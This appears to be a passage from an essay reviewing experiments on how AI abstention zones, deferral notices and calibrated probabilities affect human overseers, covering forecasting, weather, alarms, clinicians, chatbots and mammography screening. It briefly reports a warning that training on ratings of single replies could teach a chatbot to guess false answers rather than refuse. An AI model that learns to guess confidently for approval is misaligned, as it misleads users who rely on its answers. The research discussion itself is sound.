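| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Three bands lose about as much as the three labels in the insurance example. Replacing the 30% and 80% probabilities with 50% would raise the calibrated model's Brier score by 17%, from 0.075 to 0.088.

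More skilled forecasters lose more from rounding. The superforecasters' figures look dramatic partly because their scores were very low to begin with. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 17% scores 0.0289, which is 289 times as high but still a small error. Even so, rounding to three categories will probably waste more of an AI's skill as its forecasts improve.

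Most of the superforecasters' loss of accuracy came from forecasts near 0% or 100%. Rounding to seven equal bands raised their Brier scores by 86% for forecasts in the outermost bands, but by only 2% for those between 43% and 56%. By this measure, a narrow abstention zone around 50% would lose little accuracy, while a single label for everything from 0 to 14% would lose much more. Such a label would hide whether a disaster is 1% or 14% likely, which an overseer may need to know.

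On the median question, rounding slightly improved the most extreme forecasts made by the volunteers as a whole, probably because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme. This supports correcting overconfidence, which a developer can do without using categories.

These figures probably understate the loss for real readers, because they are based on the assumption that everyone reads a label as the midpoint of its band. Friedman and colleagues could not have scored forecasts written in words, since nobody can tell whether a forecaster who writes "high confidence" means 70% or 90%.

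### Weather decisions with numbers and with advice

Experiments on weather forecasts show how well people make decisions with each format. LeClerc had 304 students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 120 simulated winter days, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting risked a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so they should have salted whenever the probability of freezing was at least 17%.

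One group saw only the temperature forecast. A second also saw the probability of freezing, and a third saw that probability as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 similar days. A fourth saw the temperature with a recommendation to salt or not, which a computer calculated from the 17% threshold. The recommendation contained everything the students needed for this decision, and anyone who always followed it would have made the best choice every day.

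LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck didn't affect the results. Hullman and colleagues recommend this approach for studies of AI assistance too, because a sound decision can still turn out badly. The table covers students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, and shows how much more their choices cost per day, on average, than the best choices.

| What students saw | More accurate forecasts | Less accurate forecasts |
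|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 |

Both numeric formats did significantly better than the temperature alone, but the recommendation did not. The frequency also did better than the recommendation, but the difference between the probability and the recommendation was not statistically significant. When the less accurate forecasts came first, the format made no significant difference.

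The recommendation helped so little because students often ignored it. They didn't know how the computer had calculated it, and it often advised salting before nights that turned out not to freeze.

The students also made mistakes with the numbers. When the probability of freezing was 17% to 23%, students who saw that number failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw no number. Students who mentioned using a cut-off put it at 31% on average, far above the correct 17%. Only two of the 155 students given probabilities or frequencies described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Students given numbers still did better overall, mainly because they wasted less salt when freezing was unlikely and salted more often when it was likely.

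This supports the premise that people use probabilities badly, but the participants used the recommendation at least as badly. Advice can work better in other settings. In an experiment with 5,564 members of the US public, both simple verbal guidance and explicit estimates of uncertainty improved decisions about fictitious tornadoes.

### Categories with ideal boundaries

*Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022) tested a harder task with three options, much like accepting, rejecting and deferring. In each of 40 simulated storms, 489 students received seven updated forecasts of whether a tornado would hit their home. After each update, they could take shelter, decide not to, or wait for more information. They lost at least 303 points for sheltering, 1,500 if a tornado caught them outside the shelter, and a small number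 for waiting in the later rounds.

One group saw the exact probability, which ranged from 0 to 40%. Other groups saw categories with boundaries at 13% and 25%. Given the students' costs, the best choice was to decide not to shelter below 13%, wait from 13% to 24%, and take shelter at 25% or above. The categories appeared as official-sounding "watches" and "warnings", as colors, as percentage ranges, or as colors with ranges.

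Students could have made the best choices by matching their actions to the categories, but they made better decisions with exact probabilities than with either colors or watches and warnings. The average expected loss from poor choices was 4.1 points with probabilities, 5.8 with colors and 6.7 with watches and warnings. The difference between probabilities and warnings was about 0.4 standard deviations. Students with watches and warnings took shelter in 37% of storms, and those with probabilities in 26%. The extra caution could help if the designers had underestimated the danger, but here it mostly wasted points.

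Students did about as well with percentage ranges as with exact probabilities. They lost an average of 5.2 points with the ranges, and the difference was not statistically significant. A range such as "25%–40%" is also a category, so categories alone don't explain why students did worse when the category had a name or color and no number. An overseer might lose little if an abstention zone appeared as "10%–90%", provided its boundaries suited the consequences of her decisions.

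Students with exact probabilities decided slightly too late, about a third of an update after the best moment. That delay could matter in an emergency, although students with watches and warnings decided too early by about the same amount.

Showing a probability with explicit advice may work better than showing either one alone. Gulacsik and colleagues report that earlier research found this in simpler tasks, citing Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In the road-salting task, for example, the display could show the 20% probability and the 17% threshold. Students wouldn't have to calculate the threshold, and they could see why the computer recommended salting even though the night would probably stay above freezing.

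Other tornado research supports showing the likelihood. *The Impact of Probabilistic Tornado Warnings on Risk Perceptions and Responses* reports two experiments comparing five formats with the usual warning area on a map, which does not show how likely a tornado is. In both experiments, people understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more when the warning included the likelihood.

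The participants in the road-salting and shelter experiments were students, who may be more comfortable with numbers than other people. *Effect of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Decision Making*, a University of Washington thesis, cites evidence that a small group of people with very poor number skills may not benefit from numeric probabilities. But these people made no worse decisions with probabilities than with conventional forecasts, and all other groups benefited.

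None of these experiments used a chatbot. A weather forecast gives a probability with little other text, while a chatbot may surround a stated 60% with a fluent explanation that makes the answer seem more certain. The weather results are therefore better evidence of how people would use a fraud score shown on a screen than of how they would use a probability in a chatbot's answer.

### Why people read the same label differently

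Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. As Friedman and colleagues recount, they wrote in their report to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

When people see a category instead of a probability, they infer the probability partly from context. Gulacsik and colleagues cite evidence that readers translate the same verbal probability into a higher percentage when the outcome is more severe, so a "possible" cancer may sound more likely than a "possible" cold. In their own experiment, students who saw colors often confused the chance of a tornado with the damage it would do, even though the instructions said that the colors showed only likelihood and that every storm had the same wind speeds.

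Readers may also confuse probability with the strength of the evidence. Friedman and colleagues note that foreign policy analysts often use "high confidence" as if it meant "very likely". "Low confidence" from a chatbot could mean that the answer is probably wrong or that the chatbot has little evidence either way.

Publishing definitions helps only if writers use the defined terms and readers apply the definitions. A 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a guide that sorted 14 probability terms into seven bands. But its key judgments used none of those terms, relying instead on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence", which readers could not place on the scale.

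Readers may misjudge a probability even when the label's definition appears next to it. Gulacsik and colleagues asked students to mark how likely a tornado was on a line from "impossible" to "certain". The table shows how far their average rating exceeded the true probability when that probability was between 25% and 40%.

| Forecast format | Overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Color only | 42 |
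| Watch or warning | 34 |
| Color with percentage range | 34 |
| Percentage range only | 25 |
| Exact percentage | 18 |

Adding the range to the color reduced the error, but students did better with the range alone. Some of the overestimation may come from the rating line, because even students who had just read the exact percentage placed their marks too high.

Another explanation for the result for warnings is that the instructions defined a "warning" to mean that a tornado was imminent or already occurring, although the true probability was at most 40%. Students who took this definition seriously would be expected to overestimate the danger. A more accurate definition might have reduced the error, but the results for colors suggest that some error would have remained.

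A label such as "open" could cause similar trouble in an AI system. The designers may define it as a probability of fraud between 10% and 90%, while an investigator reads it as "probably fine" because most open claims at her last job were honest. Printing the range on every claim would prevent this better than defining the term in a manual.

### Alarms with a middle level

The best experimental support for abstention zones comes from studies of alarms. Designers of safety equipment usually set the alarm threshold low to avoid missing a fault. This causes many false alarms, and operators start to ignore the alarm. A *likelihood alarm* adds one or more levels, such as an amber warning for possible faults in addition to a red alarm for probable ones.

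In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on people who did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. The researchers found that the alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. However, the experiment had only four participants.

Psychologists in Berlin later tested the idea on 60 people running a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic monitor checked containers for faults. One group's monitor had only a red alarm and a green all-clear. The other group's monitor gave the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms, 88% of which were correct, and less reliable amber warnings. Half of each group could inspect a container before deciding whether to repair it.

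For participants who could inspect containers, the amber level worked as an abstention zone. They inspected 92% of the containers with amber warnings but only 37% of those with red alarms. Participants with the two-state alarm inspected 92% of all containers that set it off. Both groups made similar numbers of mistakes on the containers, but the group with amber warnings completed more supply orders. When participants couldn't inspect containers, the amber level reduced mistakes, because people acted on 99% of red alarms but only 31% of amber warnings.

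This is evidence that three levels can be better than two, especially when overseers are busy and can investigate the doubtful cases. It can't show that three levels are better than a probability, because nobody saw a probability for each container.

More levels did not always help. In a second experiment with 60 people and no inspection button, the researchers compared three-level and four-level alarms with two kinds of two-state alarm. Participants did best with a two-state alarm that had a high threshold. This alarm missed more faults by design, but participants almost always followed it, so they missed fewer faults overall than people with any other alarm. Ten of the 14 people with the four-level alarm ignored most of the lowest warnings, and about half of that group treated the higher warnings like full alarms, in effect reducing four levels to two.

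A simple label may have been right for these participants, who were too busy for fine distinctions and could only repair a container or leave it alone. The simple alarm's threshold also fit the scoring. A missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points, so a repair was worthwhile only if a fault was more than 50% likely. If a missed fault had lost ten times as many points as a needless repair, participants should have repaired any container with more than a 9% chance of a fault. The high-threshold alarm showed a green light for every container in the four-level alarm's lowest warning group, although those containers had an 18% chance of a fault.

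## How people act when a system abstains

The fourth premise of the argument for zones was that people treat an abstention as no advice and judge the case as they would have alone.

Many estimates of how well people and AI systems work together assume that people make the same decisions with the system as without it. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulates a system that sorts mammograms and refers the suspicious and uncertain ones to a radiologist. The simulation uses decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary practice, without AI. A radiologist working with the real system would know that it had already removed the easy cases, and might read the rest differently.

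*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists using a deployed system spent a median of 16 seconds reading mammograms tagged "normal", 30 seconds on unclassified ones, and 99 seconds on "safety net" ones. The mammograms differed as well as the labels, so these times can't show how much the labels contributed. Measuring that would require an experiment in which people judge similar cases with and without the labels.

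### A notice that improved accuracy

Bondi and colleagues ran such an experiment with the wildlife photographs mentioned earlier. They asked 198 people whether an animal was present in each of 80 photographs. The model had deferred on all 80, but the participants didn't know this. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table follow from the published averages.

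| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both the deferral and the prediction | about 59% |

The deferral notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues believe participants took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't measure how long participants looked. Adding the prediction removed most of the gain.

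Showing people only the model's prediction did more harm than good. Compared with no message, it raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly, but on those it had classified wrongly, it lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Wrong predictions could lower accuracy more than correct ones raised it even if people were equally easily swayed by both, because people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. When people saw no prediction, they were right 66.3% of the time on photographs the model got right, but only 50.5% of the time on those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore fix only about 34 answers in a hundred, while a wrong one could spoil about 50. If each prediction changed the minds of one in six people who disagreed with it, correct predictions would fix between five and six answers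 in a hundred, and wrong ones would spoil about eight. The actual results were close to this.

People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure. Showing the prediction raised agreement with the model by 11.6 points for low-confidence judgments and 4.5 points for high-confidence ones. Overseers are most likely to be unsure in an abstention zone, so a doubtful prediction influences them most there.

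The harm also depended on the model's accuracy. The two effects imply that showing the prediction would have helped if the model had been right on more than about 63% of the photographs. It was right on half, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications. In the larger test set the photographs came from, the model was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred on. At that rate, showing the prediction would have lowered people's accuracy by less than one point.

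Participants in the experiment saw predictions such as "no animal present" without probabilities. A calibrated probability would have shown them that the model was little better than a coin toss on these photographs. The result is good evidence against showing an uncertain prediction without indicating its uncertainty, but it provides little evidence about the effect of showing the probability.

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong suggestions did even more damage. In the study, 108 people decided whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. Some were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". On the ambiguous phrases, a simulated AI system gave one group correct suggestions and another group wrong ones, and abstained for a third group. People were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions,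 42% with wrong ones, and 69% when the system abstained.

Correct suggestions therefore gained 7 points compared with abstaining, a difference that could be due to chance, and wrong ones lost 27. If people reacted the same way to a mixture of the two, suggestions would beat abstention only when more than 79% of them were correct. Yet 56% of the people who got wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected their decisions. Because every group had some AI help, the experiment can't show whether the abstentions themselves changed anyone's judgment.

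### More missed treatments in hospital cases

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on 259 hospital clinicians and found a harmful effect. The clinicians read case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Heart failure, pneumonia and the lung disease COPD are common causes. Some patients have several of these diseases at once, and each needs its own treatment, so every case required three decisions, one for each disease.

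Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the researchers replaced some with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the predictions the researchers marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong. "Needless" is the share of patients without the disease who were treated for it, and "missed" is the share of patients with the disease who were not treated for it.

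| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All scores | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Deferral notice instead of the score | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores brought needless treatments back to their usual level, but missed treatments stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong scores. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not, so measuring only accuracy could have made the abstentions look neutral. Missed treatments may also be the more harmful error for this illness, as Jabbour and colleagues point out.

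They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the notice as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had to confirm that it didn't mean this before continuing with the survey. Alternatively, the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, a clinician can easily attribute the patient's breathlessness to pneumonia.

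Fatigue may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the system had withheld a score (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI). So without making better decisions, they may still have sensed the difficulty, as Bondi and colleagues think their participants did.

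A shift of this size could eliminate the benefit of an abstention zone. In the earlier insurance example, the cautious insurer's investigator wrongly clears 20% of fraudulent claims. Reviewing a claim with an 80% probability of fraud costs 1.74 on average, compared with 2 for stopping the payment immediately. Suppose the label "open" made the investigator clear 31% of fraudulent claims, a rise like the one among the clinicians. The review would then cost 2.09, and the insurer would do better to stop the payment without a review. A designer who estimated the error rate from claims the investigator handled without AI would set the threshold in the wrong place.

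### How far this compares numbers with abstention

The hospital experiment comes close to comparing scores with abstention, and abstention did better on the predictions in the table. It led to about as many missed treatments as scores did, and the rate of needless treatment was 14 percentage points lower. However, the researchers tested each group against clinicians working alone, not against the other group.

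The researchers had rescaled the scores so that 50 marked the cut-off for diagnosing each disease. The scores were therefore not calibrated probabilities, and a clinician who read 70 as a 70% chance of disease would have been misled even if the underlying model had been well calibrated.

The researchers also used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so that they could study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how well a system chooses when to abstain. But a deployed system doesn't have the true diagnosis. Only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, whereas in the wildlife study, which used ordinary confidence thresholds, the model was right 57.7% of the time in the abstention zone. A realistic zone would also withhold many correct scores, and the experiment did not measure what clinicians would lose as a result.

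The choice of cases also biases the comparison against the scores. A fifth of the predictions that a calibrated model rates at 80% will be wrong, and looking only at that fifth would make any probability seem harmful. A fair comparison has to include the other four-fifths, where the number helps.

### Effects on later advice

An abstention can also change how people treat the advice that comes after it. Simulations miss this effect if they treat each case separately. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their study, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

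One group received AI advice on every decision. The other saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice on two decisions, which the researchers picked at random from the third through sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's first choice, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

| Self-rated financial skill | Advice on every decision | Two abstentions |
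|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The abstentions made participants who rated themselves as experts more willing to take later advice. The other participants became less willing, but that drop could be due to chance. Participants' actual skill, judged by their first answers, did not predict how they reacted.

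The abstentions seem to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of advice. When an expert's first choice was poor, acceptance went from 60.6% before the first abstention to 67.2% after it. Among experts who always received advice, it fell from 56.7% before the matching decision to 41.4% after it.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment. Experts who had experienced abstentions reported less mental effort (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only about two percentage points, so something else must explain most of the 15-point difference.

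The always-advised group may have been irritated by the advice. On the two decisions where the other group saw an abstention, they got a recommendation for a different good option, even if their choice was already good. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later. However, the two groups also differed in ways other than the abstentions.

Greater acceptance was desirable here because the advice was always good. With a less reliable system, the same effect might lead experts to accept more mistakes. Participants had also read that the AI would give advice when its input was "judged to be beneficial", but it abstained at random. The results therefore show how people react when a system seems to abstain for a good reason, even though abstaining did not improve its advice.

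### Satisfaction and trust

Users may prefer a false answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a chatbot's replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. The chatbot answered every question in one group, and in the other four it refused two or four times, with or without a short reason. Half of the answers it gave were false.

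Participants partly recognized the false answers, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale. But in every group that saw both false answers and refusals, participants were more satisfied with the false answers. The table shows their satisfaction with the refusals, from 1 ("not at all satisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied").

| Refusals among 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
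|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was smaller and could be due to chance. The reason given was that the chatbot had found either too little information or conflicting information. Participants reacted similarly to both reasons, even though a user who wanted to resolve the question would need to do something different in each case.

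Refusals did not increase people's trust in the chatbot's other answers, which participants rated no more accurate than those of the chatbot that never refused. This judgment was correct, because the researchers had assigned refusals without regard to which answers would have been wrong, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A system might earn more trust over time if its abstentions made its remaining answers more accurate, but this experiment could not test that.

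The refusals also did little to lower the chatbot's overall ratings for qualities such as competence and usefulness, which were similar across all five groups. Papenmeier and colleagues had similarly found no significant difference in perceived competence or trustworthiness between a system that abstained and one that always made suggestions. A developer who asks users to rate only single replies could therefore conclude that abstention is unpopular, even though ratings of the whole system could suggest that users don't mind it.

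Developers often use people's ratings of single replies to train chatbots. Nahar and colleagues warn that if those ratings favor false answers over refusals, training could teach a chatbot to guess. The users who most want an answer may also most need protection from false ones. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and they were worse at telling false answers from true ones.

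Participants had not asked the questions themselves, and false answers had no consequences for them. Professionals who are responsible for their decisions may feel differently. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians repeatedly raised the problem that AI always gives an answer, even when they would remain uncertain. One radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

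### When the system never abstains

Answers that are always available also change people's judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from an AI model, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

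In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was about as large in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the experiment in which they got a reminder of these payments before every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

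| Condition | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people declined more often and consulted the AI less. Still, people with access to the AI declined far less often than those without it. They lost an average of 6 cents per question, while those without access lost half a cent.

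These payments correspond to an error penalty of 1, so participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI access and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, but only 17% of their responses were correct. Answering was usually sensible given how confident they felt, but the AI's answers had made them worse at judging what they knew.

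Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether people abstain, but the AI in their experiments never abstained. The results show the danger of presenting a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. An AI that abstained on these questions might have kept people from guessing, but so might one that gave each answer a 10% chance of being right. The experiments can't show which would have worked better, or whether people would abstain as rarely if the AI were usually right.

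### Why the reactions differ

Premise 4 is false as a general claim, because abstentions changed what people did in both the wildlife and the hospital experiments. The change helped in one and did harm in the other, and the studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

The studies differ most obviously in how much the system withheld. In the wildlife study, the notice covered the only question people had to answer, so they learned little from it except that the photograph was hard. In the hospital study, the notice left a gap in a list of scores. A fraud system that checks each claim for a forged invoice, an inflated amount and a staged accident could leave a similar gap, and an investigator might treat a check on which the system abstained as cleared. Jabbour and colleagues also consider partial withholding important, but neither study compared it with full withholding on the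 same task.

The measures also differed. Bondi and colleagues reported overall accuracy on photographs, about half of which contained animals. If the notice made people miss more animals but raise fewer false alarms, accuracy could still have improved, so overall accuracy may obscure a shift in the wildlife study like the one among the clinicians.

The effect of abstentions depends on expertise, though the studies measured different kinds of expertise. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstentions. Among those who had used one, they rose only from 35% to 37%. The increase was no smaller among clinicians with longer medical training, at 11 points for physicians and 10 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These comparisons were exploratory, and the clinicians with AI experience were also older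 and more likely to be physicians. In the finance experiment, the effect depended on how skilled people thought they were.

An organization therefore can't predict from job titles how its staff will react. The hospital results suggest that practice with such tools might help. The finance results suggest that confident staff might become more willing to take advice from a system that sometimes abstains, but don't show whether those staff would handle the cases well when it does abstain.

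Wording could explain some of the remaining differences. "The model defers to you" may suggest that the clinician is better placed to decide, while "No advice available" may sound like a fault. Only Nahar and colleagues varied the wording of the abstention itself, and they measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not their decisions. The hospital study shows that explaining the notice once, in advance, may not be enough. A message such as "Heart failure not assessed. Check for it separately" might reduce missed treatments, but none of these experiments tested such a message.

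### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared abstention zones with calibrated probabilities. Participants who saw the AI's output got flat predictions, rescaled scores or written advice. The tornado experiment in the previous section did compare probabilities with categories based on them, but its middle category still indicated how likely a tornado was, not that the system had no answer.

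A direct test would use the same model and the same cases for all participants. One group would see a calibrated probability for each case, and another would see labels with an abstention zone. Abstentions would have to be based on the model's uncertainty, so that the zone included correct predictions as well as wrong ones. The thresholds should match the consequences participants face, because thresholds set for different consequences would put the labels at a disadvantage.

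Two further groups would make the results more useful. One would see both the probability and the label, to test whether the probability does harm even when the label is present, as the argument for removing it requires. The other would work without AI, to test whether the abstentions were neutral. The researchers would need to count each kind of error separately and include all the cases, because a display that helps on open cases could still do harm on the others.

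The test should also last longer than these experiments, most of which took participants half an hour or less. An overseer who works with a system for months may learn what its abstentions mean or start to ignore them. She may also get better at using its probabilities.

On the hundred insurance claims, with all errors equally bad and no reviews, an ideal overseer made nine errors with the probabilities and 13 with the labels. All four extra errors were on the 20 open claims, so the labels would have to make up a difference of 20 percentage points there. The deferral notice in the wildlife study improved results by 3.5 points. If a notice like that helped as much here, the labels would do better only if real overseers failed to use most of the information in the probabilities.

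## Who sets the thresholds and who takes the open cases

Abstaining leaves the decision to someone or something else. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the person who receives it, so the fifth premise of the argument for zones, that someone is better placed than the system to decide the open cases, may not hold.

### When a case should go to a person

Suppose a model gives some claims a 60% probability of fraud, and an investigator judges such claims correctly 55% of the time. A rule that defers whenever the model is less than 75% sure would send her these claims, and she would make 45 errors per hundred, while the model would make 40. If the model is 90% sure about other claims and she judges them correctly 97% of the time, the same rule would leave them with the model, which would make seven more errors per hundred than she would.

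Research on *learning to defer* compares the two deciders instead of looking only at the model's confidence. If all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the system should defer a case x when

P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) summarizes how the approach developed. Madras and colleagues (2018) used deferral to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of a model and a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a model to predict and defer at the same time. Their training objective is *consistent*, which means that with enough data, minimizing it leads to the best combined rule for predicting and deferring.

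The rule can split an abstention zone. Suppose an investigator works from the file alone, misses two in five frauds and wrongly stops one honest claim in twenty. On the hundred claims from earlier sections, she and the model compare as follows:

| Model's probability of fraud | Model right | Investigator right | Better decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 93% | model |
| 30% | 70% | 84.5% | investigator |
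| 80% | 80% | 67% | model |
| 95% | 95% | 62% | model |

The 30% and 80% claims are both labeled "possible", but only the 30% claims should go to this investigator. Sending her all twenty lowers the expected number of errors in the batch only from 9 to 8.85, while sending her just the ten at 30% lowers it to 7.55. The right abstention zone therefore depends on the investigator, since a better one who misses only one fraud in five should get both groups.

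To apply the rule, a developer needs past cases with both the true answer and a person's decision. Bondi and colleagues had such records for their wildlife photographs and searched for the range of model scores where deferring would most improve the combined accuracy of the model and the volunteers. However, the volunteers had made their decisions without AI. The decisions should come from people who saw a deferral notice, because the notice can change how people judge.

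### When the system knows more than its overseer

If the model is more accurate than the overseer on every kind of case, the rule never sends her any. Even as a second opinion, her judgment may be too weak to change a decision. A 60% probability of fraud means odds of 1.5 to 1. If an investigator who is right 55% of the time independently judges the claim honest, the odds fall to 1.5 × 0.45/0.55, or about 1.23 to 1, which still leaves a 55% probability of fraud. Reversing the decision would take three such investigators, all disagreeing with the model. Their mistakes would also have to be independent, but in the wildlife study the volunteers and the model tended to fail on the same photographs.

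Abstention can still be useful, for example as a signal to gather evidence. Suppose the repair invoice is missing for 80% of frauds and 10% of honest claims. For a claim with a 60% chance of being fraudulent, asking for the invoice and stopping the payment if there is none would cut the chance of error from 40% to 16%, even if the clerk who asks for it is bad at recognizing fraud.

The system could also consult a second model. If two models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of yes/no cases, and their shared answer is right 69% of the time. When they disagree, each answer is equally likely to be right. But if the models make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested had this weakness, since separate runs of the same model could barely tell good code from bad.

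Some open cases can go to a default instead of a person. Doku lists fallbacks of this kind, such as showing a shopper the most popular products instead of personal recommendations. Similarly, an AI agent that is unsure whether a file matters can keep it. This works only where the default is fairly harmless. Leaving a claim open indefinitely, for example, is no better for an honest customer than rejecting it.

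An organization may still want a person to decide, because that person is accountable or because the choice depends on values. Hiding the probability is particularly harmful in that case. When a claim has an 80% probability of fraud and the investigator in the table judges it to be honest, the probability of fraud is still 63%. If she knew this, she would stop the payment and be right on 80% of such claims. If she sees only the label "possible" and relies on the file, she is right on 67% of them.

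More than one decider can handle an uncertain case. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested several ways for radiologists and an AI system to share the work on past scans. It reports that radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.83 without AI to 0.88 when the union of the radiologist's and the AI's decisions was used for uncertain cases.

### Two large studies of breast-cancer screening

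In the German and Swedish breast-cancer screening programs, two radiologists normally read every mammogram and call back, or *recall*, women with suspicious scans for more tests.

The German study, PRAIM, used software called Vara MG, which tagged about 57% of scans "normal" and marked 1.5% as highly suspicious. The remaining 42% had no label, so they formed an unnamed abstention zone. Two radiologists still read every scan. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw an alert about a suspicious scan only after they had judged it unsuspicious.

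*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swedish MASAI trial used risk scores to decide how many radiologists would read a scan. Software called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. The radiologists could see the scores and were supposed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

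| | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| How scans entered the AI group | A radiologist chose the AI software | At random |
| Basis for the cut-offs | About 60% of scans "normal", 1.5% suspicious | About a tenth of scans at each score |
| Radiologists per scan with AI | Two | One, or two for a score of 10 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
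| Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Change in number of readings | Not measured | 44% fewer |

Both sets of cut-offs were based on shares of scans, without explicit weights for a missed cancer or a needless recall. The German developers chose theirs using past scans from the same national program. The Swedish trial used the vendor's default.

Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have caused harm. More than half of the German increase consisted of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which raise the most concern about overtreatment. In Sweden, 23 of the 76 additional cancers were of this early type. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed the Swedish women for cancers that appeared between screenings and found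 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave the same share of healthy women a correct all-clear.

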